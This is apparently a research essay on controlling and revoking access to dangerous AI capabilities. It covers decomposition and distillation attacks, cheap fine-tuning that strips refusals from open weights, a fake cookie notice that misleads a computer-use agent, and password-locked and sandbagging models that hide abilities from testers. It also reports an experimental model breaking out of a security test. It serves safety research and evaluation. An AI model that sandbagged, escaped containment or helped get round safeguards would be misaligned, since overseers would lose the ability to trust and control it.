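Capabilities suit tools because a tool call specifies what it acts on, such as a file or a recipient, and passes through software that can block it before anything happens.

Some tool calls can be checked before they run but don't show what they will do. An agent that operates a computer through its screen issues calls such as "click at this position", and the same click might log in, delete a file or open a malicious site. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents but leaves out its policies on data, because a click has no meaning of its own for a policy to check. The adapted agents kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models. Attackers still couldn't add steps to an agent's plan, but they could put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and the agent would click on it because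 its plan had a branch for closing cookie notices.

A model's text is even harder to contain, because a fact that would help someone enhance a virus has no identifier and the model can express it in endless ways. CapLite's rules determine who can receive a message but don't limit what it contains. Xu and colleagues also excluded 20 test cases from each model's attack count because the attacker only wanted a particular sentence in the agent's final answer. These attacks involved no action for CapLite to check, so it has no defense against them.

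A provider can move some behaviors behind a tool. The laboratory's token could grant access to a protein-design program that runs only for holders of that token. But the program's output is data, and the token doesn't control what happens to that data once the laboratory has it.

### When the answer leaves the service

Nobody can take back an answer already given, so confining it means controlling what the recipient does with it. This is feasible if the recipient is a program that the provider or the customer controls.

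Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the internet company Cloudflare, describes an agent that compares a payment processor's report with a company's accounts every night. The agent starts with permission to contact the processor's support desk. When it fetches the report, the software blocks that contact before the model sees the contents, and keeps it blocked until the job ends. If a memo in the accounts contains a hidden instruction to send the account history to the support desk, the agent may try, but it can't reach the desk. It can post its result to one channel, in a fixed format of statuses and totals with no free text.

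The fixed format makes the confinement strong, but it also limits what the agent can output. A virology agent confined this way could indicate whether a diagnostic test passed, but it couldn't write the report the laboratory wanted. If the format allowed free text, the agent could put anything in it. Covert channels would remain in either case.

Confinement is harder when several people share an agent. In Silverlock's example, Alice may see revenue figures but Bob may not, and the agent summarizes a discussion that draws on the figures. If the system saves the summary and later shows it to Bob, it has leaked the figures even though each access was legitimate. Silverlock suggests labeling every item with the authority under which the agent obtained it, but says he knows of no widely deployed system that does this end to end. His evidence includes a set of simulated office tasks in which agents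 broke privacy rules in 15.8 to 50.9 percent of cases.

None of this applies to a person, who can repeat an answer to anyone.

### Combining permitted answers

A person can also combine several permitted answers into a forbidden result. Ransomware, for instance, needs code to find files, code to encrypt them and code to display a message, and programmers ask for each of these every day. Wybitul's decomposition attacks exploit this by splitting a forbidden request into ordinary ones. David Glukhov and colleagues had already argued in 2023 that, for this reason, judging each output by its meaning can't work as a complete defense, and that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security.

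Ordinary capabilities have a related weakness, since a program with two harmless permissions can sometimes do harm by using both. But an engineer can at least list a program's permissions and examine the combinations, which nobody can do for all the answers a model might give.

The pieces don't have to come from one provider. In 2024, Erik Jones and colleagues split harmful tasks between two models. A strong model that refused harmful requests did the difficult but innocent parts, and a weaker model that rarely refused did the easy but harmful ones. For tasks such as writing vulnerable code, the pair succeeded far more often than either model alone. The strong model's provider would have seen only reasonable questions. Tomašev and colleagues expect the same problem among agents that delegate tasks to one another, because the harmful purpose often becomes clear only when someone combines the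 results.

### Training another model on the answers

In distillation, a user copies some of a model's ability by sending it many prompts, saving the answers, and fine-tuning a second model to produce similar ones. The provider doesn't control access to the second model. Distillation therefore defeats revocation as well as confinement, because the copy still works after the provider closes the user's account.

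Early in 2026, Jackson Kaunismaa and colleagues showed that even harmless answers can help train a model for dangerous tasks. They asked well-guarded models harmless questions in areas close to hazardous chemistry, then fine-tuned open models on the replies. This closed about 40 percent of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted leading model on hazardous chemistry tasks. The attack worked better with more data and with a stronger guarded model. So when the vaccine laboratory's provider answers safe requests, which need no grant, the answers can still leak part of what the grant is supposed to protect.

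Distillation also happens on a large scale outside research. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The companies apparently wanted general skills such as coding and reasoning, but the method would be the same for virology. A copy made this way is usually weaker than the original and covers only what the answers covered, so the information in a few hundred leaked virology answers is more dangerous than their use as training data.

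### What the countermeasures cost

Rate limits are the simplest response. They slow distillation, which needs many answers, much more than combination, which may need only a dozen. Users can also easily evade them by spreading requests across accounts. The accounts Anthropic described averaged around 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks, so a limit low enough to stop them would also stop many paying customers. Limits work better on verified accounts, although the resale of accounts reduces this benefit. Agents are a further problem because they make far more requests than people do. Silverlock warns that an agent can copy a database table to an outside address before a control tuned to human speed reacts.

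Tracking means looking for patterns across many requests. A provider might notice that one account has asked about five separate steps of the same dangerous procedure, or that hundreds of accounts send prompts with the same structure. Tracking is probably the best available defense against combination within one service. But it requires the provider to keep people's conversations and link them to identities, which some customers will refuse for good reasons. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may not want anyone to hold a searchable record of its unpublished research. Tracking also produces false alarms, because a legitimate project can involve many steps of one procedure too. And the provider can't see work that someone does on another company's model.

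The provider can also limit how much the answers reveal in total. Suppose a forbidden detail has 16 equally likely values. If each permitted answer rules out half the remaining values, it reveals one bit of information, and four answers identify the detail. A limit of two bits per user would leave each user with four candidates. But two users who pooled their answers could have all four bits, and an attacker who already knew part of the detail would need fewer than four.

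In practice, nobody can measure the bits in an answer about virology so precisely, because the amount depends on what the reader already knows. Glukhov and colleagues formalized this limit in 2024 and found that enforcing it makes a model less useful, because the provider has to withhold or blur some harmless answers that would add too much to earlier ones. An honest researcher would use up the allowance as quickly as an attacker, and would start getting worse answers partway through a project without asking for anything forbidden.

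## What remains when the weights are public

Rate limits, tracking and all the controls before them run on computers that the provider owns. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own computer instead, and many people do. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, were Chinese-built and had open weights.

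Every control needs a checkpoint that the user can't alter. In Saltzer and Schroeder's tagged memory, the checkpoint is the processor. A person running a downloaded model controls the processor, the operating system, the tokenizer and the program that applies the weights, and can rewrite the weights themselves. On an ordinary computer, only the supervisor has that much control.

### What the holder can leave out or change

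Most of these controls are not meant to stop an attacker who has the weights. Lee et al. exclude such attackers from their threat model. Their inoculation token has to stop only an attacker who sees the model's output and the scores behind it. He et al. assume that every attack must reach the provider's service as text. They note that someone with the weights can reactivate locked features by fine-tuning, and can extract the password from a password-locked model. Huang and Singh assume that the attacker can't change the authorization value, the weights, the program that runs the model or the computer it runs on, but anyone who downloaded a copy with the private experts in it could change all four.

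| Control | What it depends on | What the holder of the weights can do |
|---|---|---|
| Activation edit | Software that applies the provider's edit to the right requests | Leave the edit out, or apply a different one |
| Reserved token | A tokenizer and server that write the token only for authorized users | Write the token |
| Lock adapter | Software that attaches an adapter for each locked feature | Run the base model with no adapters |
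| Expert mask | A true-or-false value from the authorization service | Set the value to true |
| Deployment gate | A server between the user and the model | Run the model without that server |

Most of these changes are ordinary configuration, so the holder doesn't need to attack the model. Publishing the reserved token would be especially bad, because the file would contain both the hazardous knowledge and the label that brings it out.

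A developer could merge LOCKET's adapters into the weights before publishing them, so that no unlocked base model would be available. The lock would then be a trained refusal like any other, and its value would depend on how hard it is to remove.

Judging from how the controls work, all four properties of a capability fail once the weights are public. The permission can be forged, because anyone who holds the weights can put the model into any state that the provider's software could. Attenuation fails because someone who receives a weakened model can train it further, possibly beyond what the developer meant to give. Confinement fails because the holder can copy the file for anybody, and revocation fails because the developer cannot withdraw those copies.

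### How cheaply refusals come off

Researchers showed in 2023 and 2024 that refusals trained into a model are easy to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects the early results. One group undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, then a large open model, for less than $200 of computing. Another undid a model's safety training with roughly a hundred examples. A third found that fine-tuning on harmless data could also weaken refusals, so a company could weaken them by accident. A closed model whose provider offered fine-tuning as a service had the same weakness, but the provider could have switched the service off.

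The broadest recent measurement is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 open models, most with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, against nine kinds of tampering. It tried 40 settings for each pair of model and attack. A harmfulness score from 0 to 1 measured how fully, specifically and convincingly a model answered harmful requests. *TamperBench* excluded attacks that lowered a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, by more than a tenth.

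Every model exceeded 0.74 under at least one attack. The models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special defense reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The cap on lost ability makes these figures more meaningful, because tampering can also damage a model's general abilities. Without the cap, one search lowered Qwen3-8B's exam score from 59 to 18 percent, and a model that damaged may comply with every request but give little useful help.

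There is no sign so far that size protects refusals, though larger models were tested less. Qwen3-32B reached 0.88, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model under the same attack. These are not the strongest open models of late 2026, and the score doesn't measure whether a harmful answer is correct.

Proud and Fram (2026), of the AI company Reflection, looked more closely at how much ability returns with compliance in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*. They used harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, such as invented facts about film directors. One defense they tried on Qwen3-8B plants a decoy to mislead attackers about the refusal direction in the model's activations. Five defended versions refused at least 98.6 percent of the test questions before an attack and at most 3.1 percent afterwards.

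The five attacked models named the right director 0 to 46 percent of the time, compared with 57 to 61 percent for models without the decoy. But they still picked the right director out of four names 94 to 99 percent of the time, so most of the knowledge was still there. Proud and Fram aimed the attack only at the refusals, and don't know how much more an attack aimed at the facts would have recovered.

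### Training refusals to last

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make such changes fail. In the best-known method, TAR, which Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024, the developer simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that these attacks make little progress. The developer hopes that real attacks will then be too slow to be attractive.

The idea has done poorly in later tests. Hossain and colleagues cite a review of the field which found that developers often report defenses that resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers have confirmed several hundred at most. On the published TAR model, tampering reached a worst-case score 0.12 lower than on the undefended model. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended model. About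 8 points of that gap came from failing to follow the answer format. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR to three models themselves, it lowered the average score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and had no effect on the other two.

Some defenses did work against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 steps on data that was only 2 percent harmful. After tuning, one of them, Booster, cut Qwen3-8B's score under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defenses could help a provider that hosts fine-tuning for customers, since the provider can limit the training and screen the data. They are much less useful for a published model, because whoever has the weights decides how strong the attack is.

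A defense against one attack may also do nothing against another. Proud and Fram trained Qwen3-8B to keep refusing while they removed the refusal direction. Its refusals survived that kind of attack 89 to nearly 100 percent of the time, compared with zero for plain refusal training. But eight steps of fine-tuning removed the refusals from both versions. They didn't test fewer steps, so one version may have lasted slightly longer than the other, but hardly long enough to help.

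### Deleting the ability afterwards

If refusals are this easy to remove, a developer might prefer to remove the underlying ability before publishing the weights. Proud and Fram tried to do this. A useful edit would remove one ability, resist attempts to restore it and leave related abilities intact. None of the methods they tested did all three.

Their main test was to remove the model's ability to write Perl without harming its Python or Bash, which they measured by running the programs it wrote. Editing a single layer removed Perl gradually, and in all five runs they could stop before measurably damaging anything else. After training on just eight examples, all five models recovered at least half of what they had lost. Edits spread across all 36 layers were hard to control. In one run, the share of Perl problems solved fell from 45.5 to 11.4 percent within six training steps, and in other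 runs Bash got worse before Perl was low enough.

Facts proved just as hard to delete. Two defended versions of Qwen3-8B refused all 159 questions in a geography test. The researchers recovered many of the answers without altering the weights. They had a weaker model suggest several answers to each question, then asked the defended versions whether each answer was right. When the correct answer was on the list, the defended versions picked it 90.8 percent of the time, close to the intact model's 96.2 percent.

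Publishing a model can even undo part of an edit that changed its weights only slightly. Developers usually train with 32-bit numbers and release 16-bit ones, and the rounding discards any change smaller than roughly 0.2 to 0.4 percent of a weight. In two early runs, the edit's effect on the model's probability of writing correct Perl was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the 16-bit copy. The calculation changed along with the storage format, so rounding may not explain the whole difference. A developer would still be wise to test the exact file it intends to release.

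The models were small and the topics harmless, and better methods may come. For now, Proud and Fram conclude that deletion after training can't by itself support the case for a safe open release.

### Leaving the knowledge out

The most durable result so far comes from never teaching the model the material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without dual-use biology. Their filter had two stages:

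1. A keyword search looked for terms that another model had extracted from about 24,000 papers related to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two such terms stayed in, which settled more than 90 percent of cases.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and removed those it judged hazardous.

The strongest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the keyword search caught, which was 8.4 percent of documents in the main training phase and 9.4 percent in a final phase with more scientific text. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

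The filtered models substantially resisted relearning the filtered-out knowledge through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times what the older safeguards could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful material. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability outside biology in the filtered models.

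That is a large improvement, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, so a determined group could go much further. The models were also fairly weak, with the unfiltered one getting about half of the WMDP-Bio questions right. A stronger model might work out more of the missing material from what remains, a problem Siddiqui and colleagues raise about filtering in general. The effect on legitimate virology is also unclear, because O'Brien and colleagues left the virology exam out of their measure of harmless biology after finding that it overlapped too much with the hazardous test.

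Filtering also fails when the user supplies the information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the abstract of a particular paper. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using it, as intended, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and a supplied text together. The researchers point out that a person who can find the paper for the model could also read it, so the model may add little. That argument is weaker when the information is spread across many papers that take an expert to combine.

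Filtering can't serve as a revocable grant, because the vaccine laboratory downloads the same model as everyone else, with the same knowledge missing. For hosted models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the dual-use knowledge in a separate database that the model can consult only when it serves a trusted user. Access to a database is as easy to control as access to a tool, and the owner can revoke it at any time. This could also work with a published model if the database stayed on somebody's server. However, the laboratory would keep whatever it had already read, and anyone who had the same papers from elsewhere wouldn't need the database.

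### Could a lock survive publication?

Cryptography can preserve one of the four properties even when everybody has the weights. A digital signature uses two keys: a private one that signs messages and a public one that anyone can use to check them. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 how a dishonest contractor could train a classifier with a backdoor that changes its decision when the input carries a valid signature, hidden in small details of the data. If the signature scheme is secure, someone who can only submit inputs can't find one that triggers the backdoor. Seeing some signed inputs doesn't help anyone make a new one.

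A developer could turn this around and have a model answer virology questions only when the request carries a signature from the developer. Suppose the network computes v, which is 1 for a valid signature and 0 otherwise, and then outputs:

y = v·f(x) + (1 − v)·r

Here f(x) is the useful answer and r is a refusal. The published weights contain only the public key, so someone who has them still can't forge a signed request that makes v equal 1. But they can edit the network and replace v with the number 1.

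Hiding the check would make it harder to remove. Goldwasser and colleagues also described backdoors that stay hidden from someone who can read all the weights, though only for simple networks trained in a particular way. But an attacker can damage a check without finding it, since fine-tuning also changes the network around it. The proof covers detecting a backdoor and doesn't address whether the backdoor stays in place.

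Program obfuscation is meant to fill this gap by turning a program into a form that still runs but that nobody can understand or usefully edit. In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that the ideal version, which reveals nothing beyond inputs and outputs, is impossible for some programs. A weaker version guarantees only that if two programs of the same size always behave identically, nobody can tell their obfuscated forms apart. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai built this kind from well-studied mathematical assumptions in 2020. The weaker guarantee doesn't by itself ensure that a lock is protected, because a locked model and a model that lacks the ability behave differently on signed requests. Known constructions are also far too slow for a language model.

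Even a perfect obfuscated lock wouldn't allow revocation offline. The model could reliably reject an expired signature only if it received the correct date, and whoever holds the weights controls what date it receives.

Ordinary encryption is practical today. A developer could publish the virology module in encrypted form and give the laboratory the key, so outsiders couldn't use the file. But the laboratory would have the decrypted module permanently, and one careless or dishonest employee could leak it to the public.

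Attested hardware keeps the key away from the laboratory too. Some server processors and graphics chips can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't read or change. The steps are roughly these:

1. The chip measures the software in the protected area and signs the measurement with a secret key from its manufacturer.
2. The developer's key service checks the signature and confirms that the software is an approved version, with its checks intact.
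3. The service sends the decryption key to the protected area, where the software unlocks the weights and answers requests.

This restores the checkpoint, and the developer can revoke access by refusing to renew the key. It works only if the manufacturer protects its keys, the approved software has no exploitable flaws, and the chip can withstand an owner who can open the case. The last condition is doubtful, because in October 2025 academic researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret signing keys from some fully updated machines using less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory.

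It is also now a hosted service in the laboratory's own building rather than an open release. The laboratory can't inspect the weights, fine-tune them freely or run them on other hardware, and the model stops working if the developer withdraws the key. This may suit the laboratory very well, since its unpublished data needn't leave the premises, but researchers who want to study or change the model gain almost nothing from it.

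### Copies that nobody can recall

When Anthropic withdrew two models in June, no customer had a copy that kept working. A developer cannot withdraw an openly released model this way. O'Brien and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report, which warns that there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". In Redell's terms, the developer has handed out a direct reference to the object, and a forwarder set up afterwards cannot control access through that reference. The developer can publish a version with stronger refusals, but anyone who prefers the old version can keep it.

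The only effective decision therefore comes before release. DeepSeek, one of the leading Chinese developers of open models, published a policy on December 3, 2026 that accepts this. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, explains that the company assesses open releases separately from its web and programming services, because the guardrails on its servers don't travel with the weights. It tests every model it plans to release openly without those guardrails, and sorts it into one of three levels in each area of risk:

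- L1: the model is less able than the strongest existing open model. DeepSeek can release it after the usual safety tests.
- L2: it matches or beats the strongest open model but falls short of the leading closed ones. Release requires further analysis, safeguards and approval from an internal committee.
- L3: it matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek can release it only if its analysis documents a margin of safety below the company's limit.

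Denying release at L3 unless someone shows that it is safe follows Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. The weak point is that the levels are relative. Each open release, by any company, raises how capable a model can be and still count as L1, so a model that would need committee approval today could pass with ordinary tests next year without becoming any safer. This is partly reasonable, since a model adds less risk if an equally capable one is already public. But a series of releases that each add a little risk could together add a lot.

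If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Proud and Fram's results suggest that the company shouldn't rely on removal unless it retrains the model on filtered data.

### The case for publishing anyway

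A company that never published weights would avoid all these problems, but the public would lose a good deal. In Hall's account, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test in the summer of 2026 and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face wanted to analyze the malicious code, but the American commercial models it tried first refused to read some of it, so it used a Chinese open model. A verification program might have helped, but an open model requires no application and can't be withdrawn during an emergency.

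Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer security at Cambridge, told Hall that academics who research attacks find it much harder to get special access than those who research defense. Open models give attack researchers another option. Ion Stoica of the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable models from malicious users elsewhere, and he objects to leaving the most powerful systems with a few companies. DeepSeek argues that openness supports research, transparency and society's defenses. In 2024 the US government's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, though it recommended watching for changes as models improved.

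The argument that dangerous users will find another model is good when another open model already has the same ability. It can't justify the first open release of an ability, and that release can't be taken back. The other benefits of open weights depend much less on dangerous knowledge. Most people who download a model want to write software, study how the model works or keep their data private, and wouldn't notice that detailed virology was missing.

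A developer could therefore publish most of a model and keep the restricted module on its own servers. Huang and Singh's design makes this easy because their training leaves the public model unchanged. But the developer would have to keep virology knowledge out of the public part from the beginning, as Roland and colleagues did with their modules. Proud and Fram plan to test this kind of training next, since deleting knowledge after a model has learned it has gone so badly.

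The laboratory would then run the public part on its own machines for daily work and send its virology questions to the hosted version, where the developer could check and revoke the laboratory's access. Nobody has yet tried this with a leading model, and it has two weaknesses. First, a customer could distill the module's answers into the public part, and already having those weights makes this easier. Second, the module would be an attractive target for theft, because it is much smaller than the whole model and everyone already has the part it fits into. A single leak would have the same effect as publishing the whole model.

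## Testing whether a grant holds

A provider that keeps a model's virology capability on its own servers still has to test whether that control works, and a few refusals in a chat window are not enough evidence. The procedure below draws mainly on Huang and Singh's tests of their private experts and on guidance from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

| Step | What the tester does | Sign of failure |
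|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Writes down the grant, the attacker and everything the claim trusts | No possible result would count against the claim |
| 2. Switching | Runs the same requests with access allowed, denied and restored | A restricted component runs during denial, or restored access differs from the original |
| 3. Surroundings | Measures the behaviors outside the grant | One of them opens up, or gets worse by more than a limit set in advance |
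| 4. Bad input | Sends malformed credentials, mixed batches and old cached state | A request gets something its own permission doesn't cover |
| 5. Revocation | Withdraws access while sessions are open | A session outlasts the promised limit |
| 6. Repetition | Repeats denied requests as often as an attacker could | The behavior appears more often than the provider can accept |
| 7. Elicitation | Tries to bring out the ability by fine-tuning | The ability returns in a model that supposedly lacks it |

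### Scope

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) recommends that developers start by turning each policy into a requirement that a test could show is unmet, and that they name the attackers they have in mind. For example, the policy "Users may not request dangerous virology" could become the requirement "An outsider with an ordinary account and a month of free time can't get these virology answers."

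A lock that survives stock tricks, such as telling the model that the world is about to end, may still fail quickly against an attacker who has a copy of the model to practice on. He et al. tested LOCKET against both kinds of attack.

The tester also has to list the trusted computing base. Huang and Singh include their own audit instruments in it, because a tester who relies on a log is trusting whatever wrote it.

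One test per model isn't enough. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends separate results for each major way of deploying a model, because safeguards can differ between access tiers and platforms. It also notes that current evaluations mostly examine safeguards in the model and don't cover the whole system, including access controls. Access controls determine who is granted which capabilities, so these evaluations don't fully test whether a grant holds.

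### Allow, deny, restore

Huang and Singh ran the original model first, then the modified one with access allowed, denied and restored. The allowed run matters because a system that is broken for everybody would pass every denial test. The restored run shows that the denial came from the switch rather than from lasting damage.

The answers alone are poor evidence of whether a grant holds, since the switched-off adapter that kept running did not visibly change the scores. So Huang and Singh also counted what ran. The routing software logged its choices, and separate counters attached to the 32 private experts recorded 931 calls covering 11,616 rows of input. The two records matched exactly, so a bug in the log is unlikely.

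A trained refusal has no separate component to count, so a tester can examine only the model's answers and perhaps its activations. This disadvantage of trained locks doesn't appear in a table of refusal rates.

### Behaviors outside the grant

A control can pass every test of the behavior it restricts and still damage the rest of the model, as He and colleagues found with earlier password locks. A grant can also unlock more than it should. For example, a steering grant for cybersecurity can also unlock chemistry. For virology, the tester therefore has to measure how often the model refuses harmless questions in each neighboring subject and how often it answers hazardous ones that nobody granted. Nobody can measure every behavior of a language model, so the tester should choose which ones to measure before seeing any results.

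Routine training can invalidate earlier test results. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers trained adapters for seven chat models on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. Refusals weakened in all 21 runs, and compliance with harmful requests rose by a median of 22 percentage points. For each model, three runs on the same data with different random seeds, which determine the chance elements of training, differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. A provider therefore needs to test the exact file it will serve, because repeating the same training may produce a model that behaves differently.

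### Bad credentials and leftover state

Huang and Singh's software grants access only if a particular field contains the value true. They tested it with the text "true" instead, as well as numbers, lists, empty values and the wrong field name. Such tests are useful because some programming languages treat any non-empty text as true, so careless code would accept even the text "false".

The mixed-batch test alternated allowed and denied requests in groups of eight and counted private experts separately for each request, because the batch total could look right while one customer received another's access. The cached-state test paired a denied request with values saved from an authorized one. The software should reject this combination before the model runs, and a fresh denied request should then behave normally.

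A provider that issues tokens would add expired ones, tokens with a restriction cut off and tokens that belong to somebody else.

### Timing a revocation

Huang and Singh changed permissions between fresh requests, which doesn't show how long a withdrawal takes to affect work in progress. To measure that, a tester could start an ordinary conversation, a long agent job and a second agent with a narrowed token, then withdraw the grant and send a restricted request from each every second. The tester would report the delay for the slowest session, because an attacker will use that one.

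Delays in revoking a permission often come from saved copies of it. If a server checks an account and stores the result for ten minutes, revocation can take ten minutes. LOCKET attaches its adapters once per session, so a provider that removes a feature from a customer's record may also have to end the session.

Testers also have access that somebody has to revoke. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* describes a study by RUSI, a British defense think tank, that found no standard procedure for withdrawing outside evaluators' access. Some evaluators may keep their access after they no longer need it.

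### Repeated attempts

Suppose a denied behavior appears with probability p each time somebody asks for it. The chance that it never appears in n independent tries is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each try has a 0.001 chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent tries has a 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63 percent, chance of succeeding at least once. A control that works 99.9 percent of the time will therefore probably fail against a script left running overnight. To keep the attacker's overall chance to 1 percent, the provider needs the chance per try to be about 1 in 100,000 or less. Rauba and colleagues object to output filters partly because the model behind the filter still has the ability and a user can keep sampling.

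The same average p can describe very different situations. A rate of 0.001 could mean that every prompt works once in 1,000 tries, so an attacker only has to keep trying. It could also mean that one prompt in 1,000 works every time. Repeating a prompt that fails then achieves nothing, but anyone who finds the one that works can post it online. The tester should vary the prompts, repeat each one many times, and record the results for each prompt separately.

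The tester also needs resources that match the attacker's. According to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, raising an agent's computing limit changes its measured ability. In February 2026 the institute also published an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so testing only with hand-typed prompts is out of date.

### What zero failures show

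A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true failure rate is p, then n independent trials all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a system passes all 96 trials, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3.1 percent. A system that fails 1 percent of the time would still pass all 96 trials 38 percent of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

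The formula also assumes that trials are drawn at random from the kinds of requests the claim covers. Huang and Singh picked the scenarios behind their 96 clean denials by hand, eight from each of eight families, so the 3.1 percent bound doesn't apply. Picking by hand is often the better way to find bugs, because the tester can aim at weak points. But eight malformed values may all exercise the same line of code, and they give no information about a ninth kind of attack.

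For the private experts, the code is stronger evidence than the trials. The code masks forbidden experts before the router chooses, so an argument from the code covers every possible prompt, which sampling cannot do. That argument depends on facts an engineer can check, such as whether the permission comes from outside the prompt and whether the server is running the code that someone reviewed. The trials are then needed only to catch differences between the argument and the running system, such as the adapter that kept running after its switch was turned off.

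No comparable argument exists for a trained refusal, a steering vector or a classifier. Their behavior on a new prompt depends on learned parameters that nobody can read like code, so for now testers have to rely on sampling outputs and trying attacks.

### Why a refusal doesn't show that an ability is absent

A model can refuse to give an answer it has already worked out. In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B questions with two possible answers and told it to hide the correct one. It never gave the answer, yet a linear classifier could recover the correct option from its activations every time.

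They then copied activations from a run in which the model answered into one in which it refused. Copying them at a single position in the text was enough to make the model answer. Copying in the other direction at one position didn't restore the refusal, but copying at three positions produced an explicit refusal 84 percent of the time. The model refused because it was instructed to withhold the answer, which may differ from a refusal learned in safety training, but harmful prompts showed a similar imbalance.

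### The password-locked models study

A model can also hide an ability by giving bad answers instead of refusing. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built models that do this to test whether testers could recover the ability. They treated an ability as hidden if a reasonable prompt would bring it out but the tester doesn't know which one. Under this definition, proving that an ability is absent is very hard, because there may always be an untried prompt that would reveal it.

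The main experiments went roughly as follows:

1. Fine-tune a strong model to do well at a task. For programming, this was a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters.
2. Train a much weaker model to imitate the strong one, so that it makes a genuine but poor attempt. This was usually Pythia-1B.
3. Take a fresh copy of the original strong model and train it to give the strong answers when a password surrounds the problem, and the weak answers otherwise.
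4. Try to recover the strong performance without the password, by fine-tuning the locked model on correct answers from another source.

The tasks were programming, mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. On the first three, which need long answers, a single correct example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer provides so little training signal. The explanations of code improved quickly but remained much worse than those given with the password.

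The quality of the examples mattered more than the quantity. Answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model that was often wrong, recovered only part of the performance, however many the researchers used. This is a problem when testing the strongest models, because testers may not have anyone who can write better answers than the model's hidden ones.

Training on one locked subject also tended to unlock others, even when each had its own password. This makes passwords less reliable as separate grants, because a customer who could fine-tune the model on mathematics might also unlock programming.

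Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the tester grades the model's own attempts and trains it on the better ones. This recovered most of the programming ability without any examples. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated Pythia-1B so closely that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

The locks in these experiments may have been unusually shallow because they were added by fine-tuning. In a toy task, small models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, though that was still few. The researchers also did not try to make the locks resist jailbreaks or further training, so other hidden abilities may not be as easy to unlock.

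### Later attempts to bring out hidden abilities

Password-locked models remain a standard test case. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) split researchers from the AI Security Institute and other organizations into two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and the other had to identify which ones did. After 160 hours without training the models, the second team had classified one of the five correctly. After another 80 hours in which training was allowed, it had classified two correctly.

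Fine-tuning was much better at removing the locks than at detecting them. Training on one correct example from the affected test restored full performance in every locked model. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was locked. Training on examples from tests where the models weren't underperforming didn't help. Greenblatt and colleagues also found that training on subjects outside the lock had little effect.

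For the virology grant, the tester therefore needs correct answers to the questions the provider wants to restrict, and writing and storing those answers is hazardous. An easier first step is to supply the opening words of the model's answer and let the model continue. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that this can recover part of a suppressed ability without examples or training.

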